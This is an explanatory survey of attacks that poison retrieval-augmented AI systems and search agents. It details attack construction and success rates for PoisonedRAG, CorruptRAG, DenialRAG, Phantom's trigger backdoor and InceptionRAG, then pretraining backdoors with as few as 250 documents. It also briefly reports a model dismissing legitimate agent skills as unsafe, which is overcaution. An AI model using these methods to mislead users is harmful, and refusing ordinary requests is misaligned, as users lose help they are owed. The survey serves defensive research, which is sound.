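Before PoisonedRAG, Zhong, Huang and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Retrieval Corpora by Injecting Adversarial Passages*, worked only on getting planted passages retrieved. They wanted a retriever to return the same few passages for a large number of questions, including ones the attacker had never seen. They started with a random 50-token passage and used HotFlip for 5,000 steps to raise its average similarity to a set of training questions. To make several passages, they grouped similar questions into clusters and generated one passage for each cluster.

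Against Contriever, a single passage reached the top 20 for 84 percent of unseen NQ questions, and with ten passages the rate rose to 98 percent. Other retrievers held up better. Against a version of Contriever further trained on MS-MARCO, the rate was 0.5 percent with one passage and 81 percent with 50. With 500 passages, less than 0.02 percent of the collection, every single-vector retriever tested returned at least one of them for half or more of the questions. Passages optimized on Wikipedia questions also worked in a collection of financial texts, where an attack with 50 of them reached the top 20 for 94 percent of questions.

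The way a retriever measures similarity may explain part of this. A dot product grows with the length of a vector as well as with its direction. Suppose the question about the museum's galleries has the vector (1, 0), and an attacker finds a text with the vector (2, 3). That text scores 3.4 on the car park question and 2 on the galleries question, while no genuine text scores above 1. Under cosine similarity, which ignores length, the planted text scores 0.94 and 0.55, and with k set to 2 it isn't retrieved for either question. Zhang and colleagues found dot-product retrieval easier to attack, especially for white-box attackers. PoisonedRAG's black-box texts don't depend on this weakness and worked about as well with cosine similarity.

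The passages from 2023 almost never worked on a retriever other than the one the attacker had optimized them for, and they failed completely against BM25, a standard keyword search. They also look like nonsense, so a simple filter for unnatural text can catch many of them. Zhong and colleagues did try starting each passage with a readable conspiracy slogan and optimizing only the rest. Ten such passages reached the top 20 for 60 percent of questions. A person reading the search results would see the slogan, but the experiment did not test a language model answering from those results.

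Zou and colleagues compared PoisonedRAG with texts that meet only one of the two conditions, or that meet one of them unreliably. In each cell below, the first number is the percentage of the top five retrieved texts that were planted, and the second is the attack success rate with PaLM 2.

| Planted text | NQ | HotpotQA | MS-MARCO |
|---|---|---|---|
| The question alone | 100 / 3 | 100 / 6 | 100 / 2 |
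| Passages made by the 2023 method | 99 / 1 | 100 / 1 | 97 / 3 |
| Text optimized to control a model (GCG) | 0 / 2 | 0 / 1 | 0 / 2 |
| The claim alone | 48 / 69 | 99 / 100 | 36 / 57 |
| An injected instruction | 73 / 62 | 99 / 93 | 75 / 71 |
| PoisonedRAG, black-box | 96 / 97 | 100 / 99 | 89 / 91 |

GCG is a method for finding strings of characters that make a model comply with harmful requests. The researchers adapted it to find strings that, as context, make Vicuna-7B give the target answer. The retriever returned almost none of these strings, so their success rates of 1 to 2 percent are presumably accidental matches and provide a baseline for the rows above. The question alone and the 2023 passages took almost every place in the top five but did hardly better than this baseline, so getting a text retrieved achieves almost nothing if the text doesn't persuade the model.

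Without a lead, claims missed half or more of the places in the retrieved results on NQ and MS-MARCO. They needed no lead on HotpotQA, probably because its questions tend to name the people or things they ask about, so any passage that answers one will repeat those names. An attacker who writes about a specific subject may therefore meet the retrieval condition without trying.

The injected instruction told the model to give the target answer whenever somebody asked the target question. Its results on NQ and MS-MARCO look worse than PoisonedRAG's, but the retriever returned it less often. On HotpotQA, where it filled 99 percent of the retrieved places, it succeeded 93 percent of the time. Zhang and colleagues later gave the instruction a separate lead like PoisonedRAG's. It then filled 91 percent of the places on NQ and succeeded 94 percent of the time against GPT-4o-mini, compared with 62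 percent for PoisonedRAG. The original ranking of the two attacks seems to reflect how the researchers built the instruction texts more than any advantage of false statements over instructions, although false statements remain harder to filter.

Research on product recommendations has a similar gap. Yin, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out that injection attacks with reported success rates of around 80 percent had reached the model directly, without passing through a retriever or reranker. These rates measure how well a text persuades the model once it has been retrieved, but changing a product page to make it more persuasive can also change whether the retriever finds it.

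### Rival documents in the context

Both conditions are necessary in practice, but it is harder to establish whether they are sufficient together, because the attacker tests a planted text as the only text in the context. Zou and colleagues tested this directly by keeping the number of retrieved texts at five and varying how many were planted, with the rest clean. The black-box success rates, in percent, were as follows:

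| Planted texts among the five | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NQ | 48 | 76 | 84 | 90 | 100 |
| HotpotQA | 54 | 64 | 78 | 88 | 100 |
| MS-MARCO | 44 | 65 | 84 | 93 | 99 |

A single planted text failed about half the time, even though the retriever had found it and it usually worked by itself. Passing the test alone was therefore not enough, since the first column would otherwise look like the last.

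That is still a very good result for one planted text against four others, and it shows that the model doesn't simply take a majority vote. However, when Zhang and colleagues examined the top five texts retrieved for NQ questions without an attack, they found that only one contained the correct answer for most questions. The rest were on related subjects but didn't answer the question. In many cases, the planted text therefore probably competed with only about one text that gave the correct answer.

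The experiments on N and k are consistent with this. With k at five, success rose with each additional planted text up to five, then leveled off because there were no more places to fill. With N at five, success stayed high for k up to five, then fell slowly as the retriever let in clean texts. Even with k at 50, when at most a tenth of the context came from the attacker, the black-box attack succeeded on 41 percent of the HotpotQA questions, presumably because most of the additional texts were irrelevant to the question.

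Zhang and colleagues tested adding texts that support the correct answer. They had GPT-4o-mini write five for each target question and put the question at the front of each one, as PoisonedRAG does. For 100 questions, this meant adding 500 texts to the 2.7 million in NQ. The attack's success rate dropped from 62 to 11 percent. With 30 correct texts per question, it dropped to 3 percent.

Retrieval explains some of the decline, because the correct texts competed with the planted ones for places in the top five. The planted texts' share of those places fell from 96 to 48 percent, and then to 19 percent. But retrieval can't explain all of it. In the earlier PaLM 2 experiments on NQ, claims without a lead also held 48 percent of the places, and they succeeded 69 percent of the time. With five correct texts per question in the collection, planted texts with the same share succeeded only 11 percent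 of the time. The models and questions differed, so the comparison is rough, but the gap is large enough to suggest that direct contradiction makes a planted text much less persuasive.

This qualifies the finding that the size of the collection hardly matters. Adding 500 passages on the targeted questions protected the system well, even though 18 million additional passages on other subjects did nothing to protect it. But it is hard for a defender to know which questions an attacker will target. The attacker may also choose one that the collection barely covers, such as the history of a small company.

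Some attacks failed for reasons unrelated to rivals. In one case, the retriever returned a clean text on the carol "What Child Is This?", and GPT-4 correctly named William Chatterton Dix as its lyricist, even though a planted text credited John Newton. In another, every retrieved text was planted. The writer model had generated them to make a false name for an ion sound plausible, but one text also mentioned that people normally call the ion acetate, and GPT-3.5 answered with that name.

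Persuasiveness also depends on which model reads the context. *RAGStress* (2026) tested five models with four kinds of corrupted text and found that the models differed greatly in how they weighed retrieved text against what they had learned in training. A model's accuracy without retrieval did not reliably predict how well it resisted corrupted text. Moderate contradictions could do more harm than obvious ones, which suggests that an attacker may gain more from moving a closing time by two hours than by ten.

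A truly sufficient condition would require the model to give the target answer when its context contains P and everything else the retriever returns. This is the original optimization problem, which the attacker can't evaluate without the knowledge base and the model. The check with the text alone is a substitute that works best when there are few unpoisoned documents or they don't address the question.

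### Rerankers

In PoisonedRAG's main tests, the retriever's top five texts went straight to the model. Many working systems put a reranker in between, usually a cross-encoder, which reads the question and a candidate text together instead of comparing two separate vectors. A planted text must then rank highly with both the retriever and the reranker before the model sees it.

*When Poison Fails After Retrieval* (Nie, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested black-box PoisonedRAG on six models, including GPT-4o, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-Max. With only a retriever, the attack succeeded on 86 to 93 percent of NQ questions, depending on the model. When the system also split documents into chunks and reranked them, the success rate fell to 12 to 15 percent.

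They offer two explanations. Rerankers favor passages that make sense by themselves and answer the question directly, and a text can closely resemble a question without doing either. Chunking can also cut a planted text in two. To measure the effect, they divided the retrieval score of the best chunk by the score of the whole document. With chunks of 128 characters, the median ratio for PoisonedRAG was 0.32, far below the 0.70 at which a reranker reliably promotes a chunk. A cut could also separate the lead from the claim, and the attack was designed to keep them together.

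The comparison doesn't separate chunking from reranking, and the size of the difference is a little puzzling. A black-box PoisonedRAG text consists of the question and a short answer to it, which a reranker should rank highly. At around 250 characters, it would also fit whole into their largest chunks, which held 512. Some of the figures are hard to reconcile too. For GPT-4o without reranking, they report 33 percent correct answers and an 88 percent attack success rate, so either many responses contained both the correct answer and the attacker's, or the two numbers describe different sets of questions.

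*SilentRetrieval* (2026) found that reranking had a much smaller effect on a different attack. Adding a reranker reduced the share of questions for which a planted text reached the top ten from 84.6 to 73.2 percent, and larger rerankers lowered it to about 68 percent. The attack had a success rate of 41.5 percent against a reranker combined with a mixture of vector and keyword search. The benefit of reranking evidently depends heavily on the attack and the rest of the system.

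It also shrinks once attackers take the reranker into account. Nie and colleagues designed such an attack, in which every stretch of the document is a self-contained false answer. A program then adjusts the wording to raise both the retriever's and the reranker's scores, while shifting the chunk boundaries at random so that the text doesn't depend on where the document is split. The attack succeeded on 92 to 96 percent of NQ questions in the full system. Without the reranker's score in the optimization, the rate for GPT-4o fell from 92 to 56 percent. Small chunks reduced success to between 80 and 85 percent, and to between 70 and 77 percent if the system computed its embeddings from the whole document before splitting it.

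For this, the attacker needs an open reranker similar to the victim's or the ability to query the victim's reranker for scores, neither of which PoisonedRAG's black-box version requires. *Reranker Helps, but Not Enough*, a 2026 ICML paper, reached a similar conclusion with another method. Reranking strongly weakened earlier attacks, but very small changes to the wording of a convincing false document helped it get past the reranker, sometimes even when it was the only such document in the collection.

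A reranker may even make the attacker's two conditions more alike. It filters out bare questions and strings of nonsense, which are retrievable but unpersuasive, and ranks clear, direct answers highly, regardless of whether they are true. Such answers also sway the model. The museum visitor's review, with its single sentence giving midnight as the closing time, would pass easily.

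## How readily current models endorse what they retrieve

If the false museum review gets past the retriever and the reranker, the answer the visitor gets depends on how the model weighs the review against the other texts and what the model learned in training (often called its memory). To study this step alone, researchers put a chosen document directly into the context or force it into the search results.

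### Early tests of documents against memory

In 2021 experiments, researchers took passages that supported a model's answer and replaced the key name with another. Models often still gave their original answer. Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Adaptive Chameleon or Stubborn Sloth*, suspected that this happened because the edited passages were incoherent. One passage called London the capital of the USA but still mentioned the Washington Monument.

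They asked each model a question without documents and recorded its answer. ChatGPT then wrote a fluent passage supporting a different answer. When the model saw the question again, this time with passages, it had to choose between the two answers or say it was uncertain. The measure was

M = f_m / (f_m + f_c)

where f_m counts the cases in which the model kept its answer from memory and f_c those in which it switched. For questions about well-known and obscure people, places and works, M was as follows, in percent.

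| Passages in the context | ChatGPT | GPT-4 | Llama 2 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two against memory | 3.7 | 8.9 | 2.6 |
| One for, two against | 30.0 | 50.3 | 34.6 |
| One for, one against | 43.0 | 65.4 | 58.4 |
| Two for, two against | 63.3 | 75.4 | 65.1 |

When all the passages contradicted a model's original answer, the model almost always switched. A single passage supporting that answer made it much less likely to switch, which fits the finding that adding correct texts to a knowledge base sharply weakened PoisonedRAG. Xie and colleagues call this confirmation bias, though with one passage on each side ChatGPT still switched more than half the time. GPT-4 kept its answer about 80 percent of the time when the question concerned the most popular subjects. The order of the passages also mattered for some models. Llama 2 7B kept its answer in 33 percent of cases when the supporting passage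 came first and 83 percent when it came last.

*ClashEval* (Wu, Wu and Zou, 2024) tested models on documents with errors of different sizes. It used 1,294 questions on subjects such as drug doses, sports records and news, and altered the answer in each source document, for example by multiplying a number by anything from 0.1 to 10. When GPT-4o answered correctly without the document but the document was wrong, it switched to the document's answer 61 percent of the time. Claude Opus did so 31 percent of the time. The models were less likely to adopt larger errors. For example, without a document, GPT-4o gave 20 mg as the maximum daily dose of olanzapine for agitation (the reference answer was 30 mg). It adopted an altered figure of 45 mg but went back to 20 mg when the altered figure was 300 mg.

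Models were also moderately less likely to take an answer from the document when they were more confident in their own. Wu and colleagues measured confidence as the probability the model assigned to its own answer before seeing the document. For every 10-point rise in that probability, the share of answers taken from the document fell by 1 to 4.5 points, depending on the subject.

In *What Evidence Do Language Models Find Convincing?*, Wan, Wallace and Klein (2024) gave models disputed questions, such as whether aspartame is linked to cancer, along with pairs of real web paragraphs that supported opposite answers. They calculated each paragraph's win rate, the share of pairings in which the model gave that paragraph's answer. Paragraphs that closely matched the question tended to win. Adding a line that said which question the text was about raised the win rate substantially, but adding scientific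 references or making the tone more neutral either had no effect or lowered it slightly. This supports Zou and colleagues' suspicion about the opening question in PoisonedRAG's texts. GPT-4 was a partial exception, since its choices did not track similarity to the question in the same way.

### Newer models and a single false document

Models have improved a lot since then, but a plausible document on its own still overrides much of what they know. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026) cites a test in which GPT-5.2's accuracy on questions it should answer from memory fell from 89.2 to 33.7 percent when the context plausibly contradicted that memory. In *The Facade of Truth* (2026), GPT-5 recognized 95 percent of the hardest false claims when it saw no evidence for them. It recognized 39 percent when it saw fabricated evidence, and 25 percent after that evidence had been revised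 four more times.

Luo, Rath and colleagues (2026), in *Choosing a Side is not Enough*, tested GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and two open-weight models. They used 86 advanced questions in psychology, economics and health that every model answered correctly at least 80 percent of the time, and gave each model a document arguing for a wrong answer. In most cases the models chose the document's answer, with GPT-5.4 and Claude rejecting it most often. In some cases, the models may have taken the question to be about the document. They resisted better on an older benchmark whose claims are openly absurd.

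### The 2026 endorsement study

A search agent chooses its own searches, reads more than one document and writes a recommendation. In *How Much Can We Trust LLM Search Agents?*, Chen, Ren and colleagues (2026) measured how often 13 models in this role endorsed an invented product or service. They wrote 44 requests, 11 each on health, finance, consumer technology and law. For each request, they saved ten real Google results and replaced the top one or top three with their own pages. Unlike experiments on the live web, this guaranteed that the agent would receive the planted pages.

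One user, for instance, asks about supplements for type 2 diabetes, and the attacker wants the agent to recommend the nonexistent GlucoBalance Pro. Chen and colleagues tried six versions of the attack:

- **Hidden instruction (Mode 1A).** The page looks neutral to a human reader, but its code contains text that tells the model to present the product as an established option.
- **Hidden claim (also Mode 1A).** The same hiding places contain a made-up study result and no instruction.
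- **False snippet (Mode 1B).** The summary shown in the search results promotes the product, but the page never mentions it.
- **Forged authority (Mode 2A).** One page imitates an institutional or expert source, such as a systematic review in a fake journal.
- **Synthetic consensus (Mode 2B).** Three pages of different kinds, such as a news article and a forum thread, recommend the product without referring to each other.
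- **Citation chain (Mode 3).** A forged authority recommends the product, a review cites the authority, and a forum post cites both.

GPT-5.4-mini judged whether each answer endorsed the product. Hedged recommendations counted, so an answer that suggested the supplement but advised consulting a doctor was a successful attack. GPT-5.4-mini was also one of the models under test, but Claude Opus 4.7 reviewed a sample of GPT-5.4-mini's verdicts on its own answers and agreed with all of them. After the researchers corrected one wrong verdict by hand, none of the 572 runs without planted pages had produced an endorsement.

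The table gives the attack success rates in percent for five of the models and the average for all 13.

| Attack | GPT-5.4-mini | Grok 4.3 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | All 13 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden instruction | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 2.3 | 0.3 |
| Hidden claim | 0.0 | 0.0 | 2.3 | 4.5 | 18.2 | 2.4 |
| False snippet | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 2.3 | 2.3 | 1.2 |
| Forged authority | 0.0 | 6.8 | 11.4 | 18.2 | 27.3 | 14.2 |
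| Synthetic consensus | 2.3 | 9.1 | 9.1 | 52.3 | 72.7 | 24.8 |
| Citation chain | 2.3 | 29.5 | 31.8 | 50.0 | 65.9 | 37.2 |
| All attacks | 0.8 | 7.6 | 9.1 | 21.2 | 31.4 | 13.4 |

Claude Sonnet 4.6 endorsed nothing in 264 attempts. It often pointed out that some results looked coordinated and based its answer on the others. GPT-5.4-mini did nearly as well, but it averaged only 1.36 searches per task, which suggests that it relied mostly on memory. Cheaper models from the same companies were usually easier to mislead. Claude Haiku 4.5, for example, was misled 12.5 percent of the time.

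For Gemini 3 Flash, a hidden claim worked eight times as often as a hidden instruction in the same place. Chen and colleagues argue that safety training has taught models to refuse instructions found in web pages but done much less to make them doubt evidence. Success also varied by subject. Across all models, citation chains succeeded in 66 percent of consumer technology cases and 18 percent of finance cases.

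Planted pages can also affect an answer that does not endorse the product. A judge scored each answer from 0 (in line with a reference answer) to 1 (entirely on the attacker's side), and the researchers subtracted the score of the same model's answer without an attack. Among answers that resisted a citation chain, 15 percent still moved at least 0.3 toward the attacker's position. Eight of Claude Sonnet 4.6's 264 answers moved this far, although the model never endorsed the product.

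These rates are much lower than those for single false documents, probably because the agents also saw at least seven real results that recommended established products. The brand the attacker promoted was also absent from every model's training data, which may have made the models less likely to endorse it.

### Authority, repetition and agreement

Forged authority worked moderately well on search agents, although scientific references had little effect in Wan and colleagues' 2024 experiments. One likely reason for the difference is that Wan and colleagues had removed web addresses and dates, so the models were given scholarly-sounding text with little sign of who had published it.

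Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, tested the effect of the publisher. They showed 13 open-weight models two tables that disagreed about a fictional person, place or product, so the models could not answer from memory. Adding a source to each table changed the probability of each answer. Overall, the models favored government sources over newspapers, and newspapers over private individuals and social media users.

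When the table from a social media user appeared twice, this ranking reversed and the models favored that table over the government's, with an average shift of 30 percentage points. The shift was 34 points when the two identical tables came from different users, but only 6 points when a single copy carried both users' names. The shift evidently depended on the repetition of the text and little on how many users were named as its source.

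Chen and colleagues found the reverse with Gemini 3 Flash. Showing the same forged authority two or three times made almost no difference, but with synthetic consensus the success rate rose from 39 percent for one page to 55 percent for two and 77 percent for three. The position of the pages, at the top, middle or bottom of the results, had no statistically significant effect. The findings may conflict because one extra copy in the experiment with tables turned an even split into a majority, whereas the copies in the search results still appeared alongside several real pages. The models also differed, and we can't tell from either experiment which result is more typical. If Chen and colleagues' finding holds more widely, removing duplicates from a knowledge base will do little against an attacker who can write three different pages.

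One defense was a prompt that told the agent to treat web content with suspicion and to look for two or three independent sources before accepting a claim. An attacker can satisfy this common advice by planting three pages that appear independent. The prompt lowered the overall attack success rate from 17.4 to 6.1 percent for MiniMax-M2.7, but only from 31.4 to 24.6 percent for Gemini 3 Flash. For citation-chain attacks, Gemini's rate was 68.2 percent with the prompt and 65.9 percent without it.

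The software around the model can raise or lower the success rate of forged authority. The rate for Gemini 3 Flash rose from 27.3 to 59.1 percent when it ran inside OpenClaw, an open-source agent framework, but the same framework reduced it for two other models.

### Openness to correction

Making a model reject every document that contradicts its memory would defeat much of the purpose of retrieval. In ClashEval, GPT-4o answered 46.7 percent of the questions correctly without documents and 94.1 percent with correct documents. On questions about recent news, its accuracy rose from 8.8 to 97.1 percent.

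Wu and colleagues compared the model's confidence in its answers with and without the document, adjusted for the fact that documents generally raise confidence, and kept the higher-scoring answer. For GPT-4o, errors from following a wrong document fell from 30.4 to 10.7 percent, while errors from rejecting a correct one rose from 2.1 to 8.5 percent. (The 30.4 is half the 61 percent given earlier, apparently because the base here includes both kinds of conflict.) The reduction was about three times the increase, but ClashEval contains far more false documents than a normal collection. On these figures, the correction would do more harm than good if the document was wrong in fewer than about a quarter of such conflicts.

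Researchers disagree on which behavior to reward. *FIDES* (2026) uses documents with altered facts, such as the wrong holder of a political office, and counts the document's version as the correct answer. Luo and colleagues would count the same answer as a failure unless the model pointed out the conflict. *Illusions of Confidence?* (2026) trains models to hold their beliefs more firmly whatever the context, but warns that this could also protect false beliefs from correction.

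Models may also resist retrieved documents most when correction would be most useful. *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge* (2026) reports that documents are less likely to change a model's answer about facts that vary over time or that people dispute, and that these traits predict resistance better than a fact's popularity does. This is hard to reconcile with ClashEval, where models followed the document more often when they were less confident, since one would expect a model to be unsure of a fact that keeps changing.

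A model can avoid part of the dilemma by reporting the disagreement and letting the user decide. In the multiple-choice test by Luo and colleagues, only about a third of answers did this. Gemini and the two open-weight models often noted the conflict in their reasoning but left it out of their explanation to the user. In more realistic writing tasks, nearly all answers flagged the least plausible documents, but only about a quarter flagged the most plausible ones, where a user would most need the warning.

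Chen and colleagues saw both kinds of error when they asked agents to recommend skills, small add-ons that give an agent new abilities. With ordinary search results, Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave no useful answer to any of ten requests about OpenClaw skills, and in eight cases it dismissed OpenClaw or its skills as fabricated or unsafe. GPT-5.4-mini answered all ten sensibly. When three planted pages promoted a nonexistent skill, Claude rejected it every time, while GPT-5.4-mini recommended it every time and supplied the install command. GPT-5.4-mini had resisted almost every invented supplement and password manager, perhaps because it had learned about established alternatives in training, as it probably had not for agent skills. Claude's caution depended partly on the stakes. When the researchers changed the request in four scenarios so that the agent would only read information, such as flight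 prices, Claude stopped dismissing OpenClaw but still failed to give a useful answer in three of them.

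## DenialRAG and how few planted documents are enough

In most of the PoisonedRAG tests, the attacker planted five texts per question and the retriever returned five. The planted texts could fill the whole context, so the high success rates may only show that they outnumbered the genuine sources. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) raised this objection in *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation*. They ran 50 questions from Natural Questions (NQ) through a system without planted texts, and for most questions fewer than three of the top five texts supported the correct answer, so five planted texts would easily outnumber them. But someone who can change one paragraph of a wiki may not be able to plant five texts, and five texts about one narrow question are more likely to attract attention.

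When Zou and colleagues tested PoisonedRAG, one planted text beside four clean ones succeeded on about half the questions, and replacing the clean texts with planted ones roughly doubled that rate. Zhang, Chen and colleagues are therefore only partly right to object that PoisonedRAG needs its texts to outnumber those with the correct answer. Since 2025, several groups have tried to reach the higher rate with a single, better-written text.

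### Texts that explain away their rivals

In the museum example, a review that lists midnight as the car park's closing time contradicts the official notice but gives the model no reason to prefer the review. Suppose the reviewer adds that the car park used to close at 8 p.m. and that many websites still show the old time. The official notice now looks outdated, and so does every other page with the same time. The honest pages contain no rebuttal, because their authors didn't know that anyone would dispute the time.

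In CorruptRAG, an attack built by Zhang, Chen and colleagues, the attacker opens each planted text with the question, as in PoisonedRAG, then calls the correct answer outdated and presents the false one as the latest finding. One version uses a fixed template. In the other, a language model rewrites the template as a passage of about 30 words, which also affects answers to related questions. The attacker has to know the correct answer, but can usually get it by asking the system beforehand.

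With one planted text among five retrieved, CorruptRAG succeeded on 84 to 98 percent of questions, depending on the dataset and which of four models, from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-4o, answered them. A single PoisonedRAG text succeeded on 52 to 83 percent. CorruptRAG did about as well when the retriever returned 30 texts. A defense that adds correct knowledge lowered PoisonedRAG's success on NQ from 69 to 14 percent, but CorruptRAG's only from 97 to 80 percent. This is consistent with the idea that one text dismissing the correct answer can discredit every source that gives it, however many there are.

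In *One Shot Dominance*, Chang, Li and colleagues (2025) try to make the planted text look better than its rivals instead of discrediting them. In their attack, AuthChain, a language model lists the chain of people, things and relations in the question and writes a passage that covers all of it. Honest sources often contain only part of the chain, especially when a question combines several facts. The model then adds an endorsement from a suitable institution and a recent date. One such document succeeded on 78 to 87 percent of questions, depending on the dataset, averaged over six models including GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3. Using only the chain or only the endorsement lowered the success rate by about 18 points.

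Chang and colleagues also measured how often false documents still mislead the model as the number of correct ones increases. They chose 118 questions that GPT-3.5 could answer without retrieval and replaced the correct answer in real documents with a wrong one. They mixed these false documents with authentic ones in different proportions, with and without the signs of authority. The table gives the attack success rates in percent.

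| Model and type of false document | 50% correct documents | 67% correct | 75% correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, plain | 37.6 | 14.5 | 7.6 |
| GPT-3.5, with authority | 71.7 | 52.1 | 47.0 |
| GPT-4o, plain | 17.9 | 7.6 | 2.5 |
| GPT-4o, with authority | 55.5 | 43.5 | 46.1 |

When three-quarters of the documents were correct, plain falsehoods almost never misled GPT-4o, but falsehoods with an invented endorsement still misled it nearly half the time. So no fixed number of correct documents neutralizes a planted one. True documents also benefit from better construction. In a companion test where three-quarters of the documents were false, rewriting the true ones as complete chains of evidence raised GPT-4o's accuracy from 79.7 to 88.2 percent.

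### DenialRAG

In *DenialRAG*, Zhurekbay, Liu and Li (2026) plant passages that name the correct answer and give a specific reason to reject it, even though naming it could remind the model of what it learned in training. In their example, the fourth season of *Chicago Fire* has 23 episodes, and the attacker wants the model to answer 24. The planted passage attributes the figure of 23 to old summaries that counted a two-part finale as one episode.

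A language model first identifies the kind of answer the question calls for and the key terms, then writes a passage of up to 100 words in the style of an encyclopedia. The passage opens with the false answer, works in the key terms, explains away the correct answer and closes with a reference to some record or institution. The attacker puts the question in front of this text to help it get retrieved. CorruptRAG also names and dismisses the correct answer, so DenialRAG's main novelty is the tailored explanation.

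Zhurekbay and colleagues compared five attacks on eight models, with one planted document per question, five retrieved texts and no defense. These are the success rates on NQ, in percent.

| Model | DenialRAG | CorruptRAG | Injected instruction | AuthChain | PoisonedRAG |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 89 | 77 | 50 | 87 | 68 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 88 | 66 | 84 | 83 | 56 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 84 | 79 | 86 | 73 | 49 |
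| GPT-5-mini | 79 | 83 | 84 | 65 | 50 |
| GPT-4o | 55 | 44 | 41 | 51 | 33 |
| GPT-5.2 | 69 | 82 | 92 | 60 | 55 |
| GPT-5.5 | 44 | 76 | 54 | 38 | 46 |
| DeepSeek-V4-flash | 60 | 60 | 34 | 48 | 49 |

DenialRAG did best on the two small open models but clearly worse than CorruptRAG on GPT-5.5. Across all three datasets, DenialRAG's average fell from 83.5 percent on the four cheaper models to 53.2 percent on the four that the researchers class as frontier models, while CorruptRAG's fell only from 76.5 to 64.7 percent. The researchers suggest that a strong model can check a claim that its knowledge is wrong, but can't easily check a claim that its knowledge is out of date. That seems plausible, since a model with retrieval is supposed to accept newer facts.

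To find out which part of the passage mattered, they removed or changed one part at a time and averaged the results over four models. On NQ, the full passage succeeded 79 percent of the time. The rate fell to 58.5 percent without the denial, 75.8 percent with a one-sentence denial, and 70.8 percent with a denial that didn't name the correct answer. Moving the denial to the end lowered the rate to 65 percent.

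DenialRAG also remained effective with more clean texts in the context. With Mistral 7B, it succeeded 87 percent of the time when the planted passage was the whole context and 93 percent when 19 retrieved texts accompanied it. With Llama 3.1 8B, the rate fell from 86 to 83 percent. Many of those 19 texts probably didn't address the question, and the researchers ran this test only on the two small models.

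The rates in the table may be too high because any response that contains the false answer counts as a success, as in the PoisonedRAG tests. A passage that discusses both the correct and the false answer seems especially likely to produce responses that report both. Voting defenses cut DenialRAG's success rate sharply, while the effects of other defenses vary more from model to model.

The older attacks also did much worse here than in their own papers. With GPT-4o on NQ, the success rate of CorruptRAG's rewritten version fell from 85 to 44 percent and AuthChain's from 81 to 51 percent. One reason is that Zhurekbay and colleagues kept only questions that the system answered correctly without an attack, but this can't easily explain the whole difference. Even if the system in the original test would have missed 30 of every 100 questions without an attack, and CorruptRAG succeeded on all of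 those, it would still have needed 55 successes on the other 70, or 79 percent, to reach 85 overall. Differences in the retriever, the questions and the attack texts may account for the rest. One planted document can evidently be enough, but the success rate for any particular model is uncertain.

### Triggers and split claims

All these attacks need a separate text for each question. Phantom, an attack that Chaudhari, Severi and colleagues (2024), in *Phantom*, describe as a backdoor for RAG systems, uses one document for every question that contains a chosen word or name, such as "LeBron James". The attacker searches for an opening string that minimizes

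L = (1/n) Σ [ Sim(P, Q_j) − Sim(P, Q_j ⊕ trigger) ]

where P is the planted passage and Q_1 to Q_n are ordinary questions without the trigger. A low value means that the passage is far from the questions as they stand but close to the same questions with the trigger added. Simply repeating the trigger in the passage did not get it retrieved. The rest of the passage contains a command and a string optimized to make the model obey it, for example by refusing to answer, insulting the user or revealing the other retrieved texts.

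Phantom resembles a backdoor from poisoned training data in that the system behaves normally until a trigger appears, but the retriever responds to the trigger, not the model. Phantom is also indirect prompt injection, since it relies on a command instead of a false statement. To craft the passage, the attacker needs access to the internals of a retriever and a model, although Chaudhari and colleagues got some passages to work on GPT-4 and NVIDIA's Chat with RTX without that access.

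*InceptionRAG* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) takes the opposite approach and splits the lie for one question across two documents. In its example, the user asks who won the 2018 World Cup. One planted document says Argentina won the 2016 Olympic tournament, and the other says the 2016 Olympic champion also won the 2018 World Cup. A model that combines them answers Argentina, although neither document links Argentina to the World Cup. PoisonedRAG would have excluded both documents because it requires each text to produce the false answer on its own.

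With these two documents among ten, the attack succeeded on 83 to 90 percent of questions with Gemini 2.0 Flash, depending on the dataset, compared with 32 to 76 percent for two PoisonedRAG texts. The split claim accounts for only part of this, because success was 40 to 66 percent without the suffixes that the researchers optimized to make the documents look authoritative and to prompt the inference. The full attack also tests up to 25 variants per question on the target model and keeps one that works. With a single pair of suffixes for all questions, the rates were 50 percent on NQ, 65 percent on HotpotQA and 22 percent on MS-MARCO.

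To get the documents retrieved, the attacker puts the question in a subject line at the top of each one and the question's keywords at the bottom. A reader who saw only the sentence about the Olympics would have little reason to suspect an attack on a World Cup question, but the subject line shows the connection.

### The dose in training

Researchers used to describe the poison in training data as a percentage, often 0.1 percent. Larger models usually train on more text, so if an attack needed a fixed percentage, poisoning a larger model would take more documents, and size would offer some protection. Souly and colleagues, from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, tested this assumption in 2025.

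They trained models of four sizes on about 20 tokens of text per parameter, with 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents scattered randomly through the data. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and twice as much text. With three runs of each combination, this made 72 models. To test for the backdoor, they added the trigger to 300 ordinary texts, let the model continue them and measured the perplexity of the continuations, which is higher when text is less predictable. A rise of more than 50 meant noticeable gibberish. With 250 poisoned documents, the rise exceeded 200 at every model size.

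The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them made up 0.0035 percent of the smallest model's standard training data, more than 20 times their share of the largest model's. The number of poisoned documents also mattered more than their share when the researchers fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B to comply with harmful requests after a trigger. Increasing the clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference.

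The figure of 250 applies to one simple behavior, and Souly and colleagues did not test whether that behavior survives the training that turns a raw model into an assistant. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, tested this with a more harmful behavior. They trained models of up to 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, including poisoned documents that linked a trigger to a command that downloads and runs a script. They then gave the models a full course of further training on clean data to make them agents that operate a computer's command line.

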